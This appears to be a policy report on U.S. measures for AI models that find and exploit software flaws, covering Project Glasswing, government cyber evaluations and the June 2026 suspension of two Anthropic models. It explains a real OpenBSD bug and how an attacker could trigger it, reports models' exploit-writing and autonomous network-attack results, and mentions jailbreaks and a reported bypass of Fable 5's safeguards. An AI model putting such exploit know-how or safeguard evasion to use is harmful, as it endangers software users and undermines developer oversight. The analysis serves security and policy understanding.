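# U.S. policy on AI models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities: national security, data sovereignty and competitiveness

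## What are these models, and what do governments weigh?

Since April 2026, some AI models have been able to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human guidance. Most are general-purpose language models that people also use to write code, analyse documents or do research. A company can use such a model to find and repair flaws in its own product, but a criminal or a hostile state can use it to break into the same product. The developers of the strongest models are based in the United States, whose government has begun to influence who gets them and when. It has supported early access for chosen defenders, set up a voluntary review before release, and used export controls to keep two models from the company Anthropic off the market for almost three weeks in June 2026.

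Foreign companies and governments rely on the same software and rent the same AI models as Americans do, and American developers want to sell to them. U.S. measures on these models therefore affect more than American security.

### How a flaw becomes a patch, or an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Not every vulnerability leads to an exploit, and turning one into a reliable exploit has traditionally taken weeks of skilled work.

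In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) describes how software flaws are usually fixed. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker directly, through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for valid reports), or through a coordinating body. The researcher commonly gives the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before details become public. The maker then releases a patch, usually with a security advisory and an entry in the international register of vulnerabilities. Users then have to install the patch. The public record doesn't cover this last step, so Mosk can date a fix but cannot tell whether anyone installed it.

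A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers know about it or use it before the maker has a fix. AI developers often use the word more loosely, for any flaw that the maker did not know about. Research that Mosk cites found that after someone detects a zero-day attack, the flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. Attackers can also wait for the patch. They read the advisory, compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and attack machines whose owners have not updated. Attacks on a vulnerability can grow by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day.

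Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the finding is useful to both defenders and attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how the bug works. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check its start. An attacker could place the start about 2^31 positions away, which overflowed the arithmetic and made the same number count as both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A defender can use this account to add the missing check, and an attacker can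 use it to choose a number that crashes the system.

The search that found the vulnerability took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### The models and the limits on them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a typical search, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and give the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, runs the program to test them and writes a report with a proof-of-concept exploit. Many copies work in parallel on different files, and another filters out trivial results. Professional reviewers then check the most severe bugs before Anthropic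 reports them. The reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports they had checked by hand.

The larger change was in the ability to write exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to write an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning.

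Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. Anthropic did not train it for hacking, so the description in Mosk's abstract, "a model for finding software vulnerabilities", is partly a misnomer. If Carlini and colleagues are right, any developer who improves a programming assistant may also make it better at attacking software, and a government cannot easily regulate hacking models as a separate class of product.

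One exception is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai deliberately trained on security tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers also offer something closer to a specialist product, with less restricted versions for vetted security professionals. Oracle points to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Such offers differ largely in who may use them and what the safeguards allow.

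On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Organisations approved for this kind of access are called trusted partners. Anthropic described the Mythos 5 rollout as a collaboration with the U.S. government. On 12 June, the government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

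Such arrangements depend on where the model weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models closed and sell access over the internet, with the models running on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The developer can then screen requests, keep records and withdraw the model. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose weights it has published, and users who run one on their own computers can omit the screening and retrain the model not to refuse requests.

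Safety classifiers do much of that screening. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier in Fable 5 flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin denies honest users some answers, but a user who narrowly gets past the classifier usually gets little that would help in an attack.

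A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, and others unlock one harmful task. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune, and aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them first.

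Deciding what the classifier should block is hard because a defender and an attacker may type the same words. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic decided to allow searching for vulnerabilities in source code but still block it in compiled programs. This is reasonable because a company normally has its own product's source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. It works less well for open-source software, whose code attackers can read too.

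### What the tests measured in spring 2026

Developers have a stake in how their models' abilities look, so the most useful evidence comes from two government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which require breaking into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A year earlier, no model could complete any of these exercises.

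These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network was an easy target because AISI gave the model access to it from the start, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

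The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 together with the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Because the flaws are already known, ExploitBench measures little of a model's ability to find new ones. The score is the share of attack goals that the model reaches, from reproducing a crash up to running code of the attacker's choice. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. CAISI published these figures in July, but the models date from the spring. It tested them with classifiers and other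 system-level safeguards switched off, so members of the public would have got less out of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8.

Mythos Preview had little or no lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert exercises. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, slightly below the institute's first figure for Mythos Preview. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said in May that OpenAI's model was comparable and generally available, which, if correct, weakens the case for holding back one company's product. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview was far ahead. The Decoder reported a separate run in which it achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on two.

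Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that part of the explanation was that Mythos Preview had two versions, and the one given to Glasswing partners was much stronger than an early internal one. AISI saw a similar jump when it tested a newer version in May, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A model's name alone is therefore not a reliable indicator of its capabilities, and a regulator who approves one version may soon face another.

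Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also performed well above an already steep trend in AI cyber capability. AISI measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of every 8 months the previous November. The exact pace is uncertain because the estimate for the longest tasks is based on only six tasks.

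### The closed models of autumn 2026

No model had finished the simulated attack before April. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". Fortune (2026) reported that in one test Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its attack.

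Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so that benchmark can no longer show which of the strongest models is better. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder set of 898 real vulnerabilities. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them, or about 17%, although the two runs may not have used the same set-up. At launch, OpenAI blocked the public from using Astra to write exploits, but it planned to let trusted users do so later.

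Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was a little more reserved. It concluded that offensive use of the model could endanger real systems, but the evaluators saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That result is hard to reconcile with a "Critical" rating unless "well-protected" and "fully hardened" mean different things, which they may. Astra was about as good at evading detection as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%).

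Anthropic's models moved too. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, Anthropic reported.

The most recent independent result dates from 1 December and comes from Zero Energy, a tougher AISI range that models a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers planted no route in, so a model has to find one they did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts that model's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also cautions that AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.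 Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Whether these models can beat an alert defender is still unknown, but it would be odd for a government to plan as if they cannot.

### Three aims and four levers

Governments responding to these models have aims that sometimes conflict. National security means keeping hostile states and criminals from gaining new means of attack while letting a country's own agencies and critical industries use the models for defence. Speed matters as much as secrecy because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that defenders have already patched.

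Data sovereignty is a state's or organisation's control over who can read its data and under whose law. A foreign bank gives up some of that control when it uses a closed American model to check its software, because it has to send its code to computers run by others. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect misuse. Anthropic says it logs every instance of human access to this data and does not train on it, but the bank's own government does not enforce those commitments.

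A related aim is access sovereignty, the assurance that a foreign government cannot switch off a system one depends on. Data sovereignty does not guarantee this. If a model runs on servers in Frankfurt, a customer's data might stay under European law, but Washington could still order the model shut off.

Competitiveness means how American developers compare with foreign rivals in sales and in how quickly they can release new models. It also affects security, because the U.S. government has more influence over a model built in the United States than over one built in China.

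Washington has four levers that bear on these aims:

- **Selected access** gives a restricted model to trusted partners before others. It lets defenders repair important software first, but it leaves firms outside the circle, many of them in allied countries, with weaker tools and no say in the selection.
- **Review before release** gives government experts time to test a model and its safeguards. It can catch a dangerous weakness before the public has access, at the price of delaying an American product while foreign competitors carry on.
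- **An export licence** is government permission to supply a controlled item to foreigners. It can keep a capability from an adversary, but in June it cost allied customers their access too, and even Americans theirs, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.
- **Limits on publishing weights** keep a model behind its developer's safeguards. They also deprive other countries of the one kind of model they can run on their own machines, where no foreign company sees the data and no foreign government can cut off the service.

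## Does early access for chosen defenders make software safer?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is the best-documented case of selected access, because outsiders can count the flaws its members publish in the international register. The counts leave little doubt that the chosen firms found and fixed many more flaws than before. It is much less clear whether their users are safer, partly because a fix doesn't protect users until it is installed.

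### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and many of the launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

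A partner runs the model on its own code, or on open-source code it relies on, then checks the model's findings and fixes the flaws. It can also test its systems by having the model attack them. In *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, Ruwitch interviewed Anthony Grieco, Cisco's head of security, whose team had the model scan 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks. Grieco estimates that the same scan would have taken people with older tools more than eight years.

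Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the trial period, partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the programme. On 2 June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looks for organisations whose code would be catastrophic to lose control of. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. Glenbrook's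 *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of countries that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. The list includes Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, and every country on it is friendly to the United States.

Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join Glasswing at any stage. Anthropic offers its services in neither country, and in September 2025, seven months before Glasswing began, it also barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. A researcher could compare the software makers that got the model with the large group that this rule excluded.

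### More flaws found and fixed

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, made that comparison in November. He collected all 176,384 vulnerabilities that entered the international CVE register between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 that appeared only in China's national database, and matched them to the firms whose products they affect. He then compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before the launch and the six months after. The Chinese group includes Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK.

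Mosk compares how much disclosures changed in each group, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Comparing only the Glasswing firms before and after April would have credited Mythos Preview with the effects of everything else that changed in 2026. Comparing the two groups only after April would have credited access with differences due to firm size, because the Glasswing firms already disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities each per month before the launch. If disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half at the Chinese ones, for example, Mosk would attribute a doubling to access, since three divided by one and a half is two. This is right only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing.

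Mosk counts the vulnerabilities in each firm's products that became public each month (N) and models log(1 + N) as the sum of a constant for the firm, a constant for the month, and an extra term for Glasswing firms once they have access. The extra term is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times as many vulnerabilities as they otherwise would have. They had averaged 29 per firm per month before access, so the increase is (1 + 29) × 1.19, or about 36 more.

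Many of the additional bugs were serious. High-impact vulnerabilities, those with above-median potential damage, rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm per month. The number of flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. AI models are best at finding memory errors, because these crash the program, which lets the model check its guess. But flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much. The median time between reserving a register number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing an old backlog.

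China regulates disclosure, which could distort the Chinese comparison group. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If Beijing had tightened these rules in response to Mythos, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and made the Glasswing firms look better than they were. Mosk checked for signs of this and found none. Flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month. A clampdown on vendors should also have raised the share of Chinese flaws published by independent bodies, which don't need the vendor's consent, but that share was 63% before the launch and 61% after it. The number of independent researchers credited on Chinese flaws rose from 50 to 57 a month. Chinese authorities could still have kept some flaws out of every public database, and public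 data would not reveal this.

Mosk also varied the comparison. The table turns his coefficients into percentages.

| Comparison | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Allowing the Glasswing firms their own growth trend | +99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk names | about +90% |
| Separating out access to Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
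| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretending that the launch came a year earlier | −3% |

The direction of the effect seems solid. It holds when any single Glasswing firm is removed, and eleven of the twelve margins of error Mosk computed exclude zero. The size is less certain. Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk separates the effect of Opus from that of Mythos Preview, the latter falls to 63%. That may be too low, because his term for Opus also covers March, when the launch partners were already using Mythos. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives the smallest effect, at the edge of statistical significance. These firms are a fairer comparison in one respect, because they could use the best public American models. But some may have joined Glasswing in June, so Mosk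 had to end the comparison in May and leave out the months when disclosures rose most. "More than doubled" is best read as the difference between firms with access to all of Anthropic's models and firms with access to none.

Anthropic also didn't choose the partners at random. They are among the world's largest software makers, with security teams that can check and repair what a model finds, so a small vendor might gain less. Results varied even among the partners. Google's monthly count of vulnerabilities rose from 70 before the launch to 671 after the June expansion, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592, but the Linux Foundation's rose only from 8.9 to 9.5.

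The model's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the funding. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 well-known organisations in June and 2,500 in July, compared with an earlier monthly record of about 490. Some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs, and the partners had up to $100 million in credits for the search. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI noted that older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves the people who check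 its reports a lot of time.

The best evidence that the model itself mattered is the rise in flaws found in-house. Before access, a Glasswing firm published about 4 vulnerabilities a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, even though independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview.

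### What happened to outside researchers

Independent researchers who search a vendor's code for bug bounties might give up if the vendor's own staff can find flaws with AI. Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers who earned credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024, and compared those who had worked mainly on Glasswing firms' code with those who had worked elsewhere.

The researchers kept working but shifted towards other firms' software. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The chance of being active in a given month did not change. If this holds up, Glasswing indirectly helped some firms that Anthropic left out, because skilled people turned to their software. But most of these researchers report few flaws, so the drop amounts to only about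 one flaw every two years, even for a researcher who had specialised in Glasswing code. Part of the drop may also reflect a decline that began in 2025.

Mosk's count of credited flaws doesn't show whether the researchers earn less, but there are signs that they do. *The bug bounty market is bifurcating*, a researcher's account, says the bounty platform HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026, before Glasswing was public. The scheme had paid out more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012. HackerOne's reason was that finding flaws had become easy and bounties don't pay for fixing them. It later cut rewards for critical flaws by about three quarters. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, other schemes are vetting researchers more strictly because automated systems flood the schemes with reports.

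The Internet Governance Project (2026) expects beginners to suffer most, because AI will find the easy flaws that used to earn them money in their first years. Mosk's data do not show this yet. The number of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities found only by people who had no credited finds in 2024 quadrupled. Some of these newcomers may be using AI tools, in which case the increase would be poor evidence that people are still learning to find flaws themselves.

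### A smaller share exploited, but no fewer attacks

Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, so a doubling of disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk tested for this using two catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a larger one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms.

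The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall by about two thirds without any drop in attacks. If 1,000 flaws are published and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. Suppose a model then finds another 1,800 flaws that no attacker knew or cared about, and the vendors publish those as well. Attackers still exploit 14 flaws, but that is now 14 out of 2,800, or 0.5%, a fall of 0.9 percentage points.

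Something like this seems to have happened. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, these made up 1.9% of the roughly 340 vulnerabilities the firms published each month. If the monthly total rises by two thirds, to about 570, the same 6.5 makes up 1.1%.

Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive. It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with large non-Chinese firms. Exploited flaws are also rare, so his estimates can rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate rise or fall.

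The result is still somewhat reassuring. A standard scoring system rated the additional flaws as just as likely to attract attackers as earlier ones, and the number with public demonstration exploits rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet attacks did not rise similarly, which Mosk attributes to attackers having limited time and picking the most rewarding targets.

Defenders want to find flaws before attackers do, which should lead to fewer zero-days. The Glasswing firms had about four a month both before and after the launch. It may be too early to tell, because before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. With so few cases, even a large improvement would be hard to see within six months.

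Mosk's attackers also lacked a model as strong as the defenders'. Once attackers have a comparable model, they could use each new patch to help them break into machines that have not received it, and the value of early access will depend on how quickly defenders use their head start.

### Finding flaws has outrun fixing them

Mosk found no sign that vendors slowed down under the load. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports a flaw and when the fix arrives. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws about as fast as before, or faster, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams behind Debian, Ubuntu and other versions of Linux also kept up, taking a median of one day from publication to fix.

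But Mosk can only study published flaws, and a firm that cannot keep up may publish later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, of any severity, at the 13 firms he studied. The two figures cover different groups, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many known flaws had not yet been disclosed.

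Anthropic's figures for open-source software show where findings get stuck. The company scans widely used projects, and outside security firms check some of the findings before it reports them to the maintainers. Other reports go to maintainers directly, sometimes at their request. A post on Openwall (2026), a site for security professionals, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, allowing comparison with Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November. The May figure for candidates comes from that day's update.

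| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number reported and still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some reports are too recent for a patch to be due, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports were sent without an outside check and may include false alarms. Checking is also a bottleneck. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94%, and Anthropic has confirmed many more bugs than it has had the capacity to report.

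Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May figures, and in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic answers that details would help attackers until a fix is out. It publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report, so that others can later check that the details haven't changed. The partners' 10,000 flaws have no such check, so outsiders have to take the word of Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic does correct its own figures. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

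Open-source projects probably lag behind large vendors because they have fewer people. Volunteers maintain many of them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly so they could keep up. Companies can move much faster when they repair their own code. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Mythos Preview can also write patches, but a maintainer still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else.

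Mosk cannot observe whether organisations install a patch after its release. The best figures on this come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures draw on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Qualys analyst Abbasi (2026), describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Organisations fixed about 30% more individual instances of flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of instances grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million (Security Point Break, 2026).

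All this predates the surge in AI-assisted bug-hunting, so Mythos Preview did not cause the backlog. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that exploited software flaws had already overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in when the model arrived, accounting for 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed, against 13% for stolen passwords. CyberScoop reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which advise security professionals, expect AI-equipped attackers to overwhelm many organisations in the near term.

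Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Ruwitch that he expects many fixes, followed by software safer than any before it, because companies will catch flaws before they release a product. This is plausible because old code contains a finite number of flaws and checking new code costs little, but it depends on somebody fixing the old code. At launch, Anthropic offered up to twenty-five times as much in credits for running the model as in donations to open-source groups. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for open-source security, including patching. Credits can speed up the writing of patches, but they do not directly pay volunteers to review them.

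### Whose software gets protected

Anthropic decided which organisations got Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others spent two months lobbying the company for access, and that OpenAI vets defenders in a similar way. Access lets a security company offer its customers something that rivals without it cannot. Both developers also sell the access they restrict, so they have a commercial interest in who gets it. Schneier had earlier described the launch, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), as a small circle of large vendors and a barrage of alarming anecdotes.

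Who gets early access matters less for users than for software makers. A hospital outside the programme still gets Microsoft's patches, whatever country it is in. But it doesn't benefit in this way for software from vendors that Anthropic did not choose, or for programs it wrote itself. Excluding Chinese firms also puts other countries at risk. In Mosk's data, the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers link into large networks of infected devices. If those flaws stay unfixed, attackers can keep using such networks against targets in other countries. But giving Chinese firms the model would be much riskier, because Anthropic could not be sure who else would use it.

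Every new member adds a milder form of the same difficulty. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. A criminal might steal any of these accounts, or a dishonest employee might misuse one. An attacker needs only one good exploit, while a defender has to patch many machines. This is a good argument for restricting access to the model, but it does not follow that others should go without its results.

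Anthropic began to act on that distinction in August. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users can give a model instructions directly. Business customers can now have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes but does not let them ask for an exploit. This should reach far more defenders at a lower risk, though a list of unknown flaws is also valuable to an attacker. Anthropic limits the scans to code that the customer owns, but ownership is harder to verify for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

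On 6 October Anthropic began letting many defenders apply for access that had previously required an invitation. Security teams can apply for one of three levels, and Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, although it has worked with the U.S. government on extending Mythos access to critical infrastructure.

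## Why were two models withdrawn in June 2026, and why did they return?

In June 2026 the U.S. government overruled Anthropic's decisions about who could use its strongest models. It acted a day after Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it relented after Anthropic tightened those safeguards and promised closer cooperation. It is less clear why this finding led to everyone losing access to two models, because officials have given several explanations and Anthropic disputes most of them.

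### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had told the government about the Fable 5 launch several times beforehand and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised his researchers' finding with White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.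 According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without further detail. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

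Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. An essay for the Harvard Law Review identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Lawyers dispute whether Lutnick could use one in this way.

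The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that evening that the company was shutting off both models for everyone. Anthropic explained on 30 June that it did so because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

Officials may have wanted the worldwide shutdown. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. The order of events supports his view, since officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down entirely before Lutnick sent a letter about foreigners. A bypass would also be as useful to an American criminal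 as to a foreign one.

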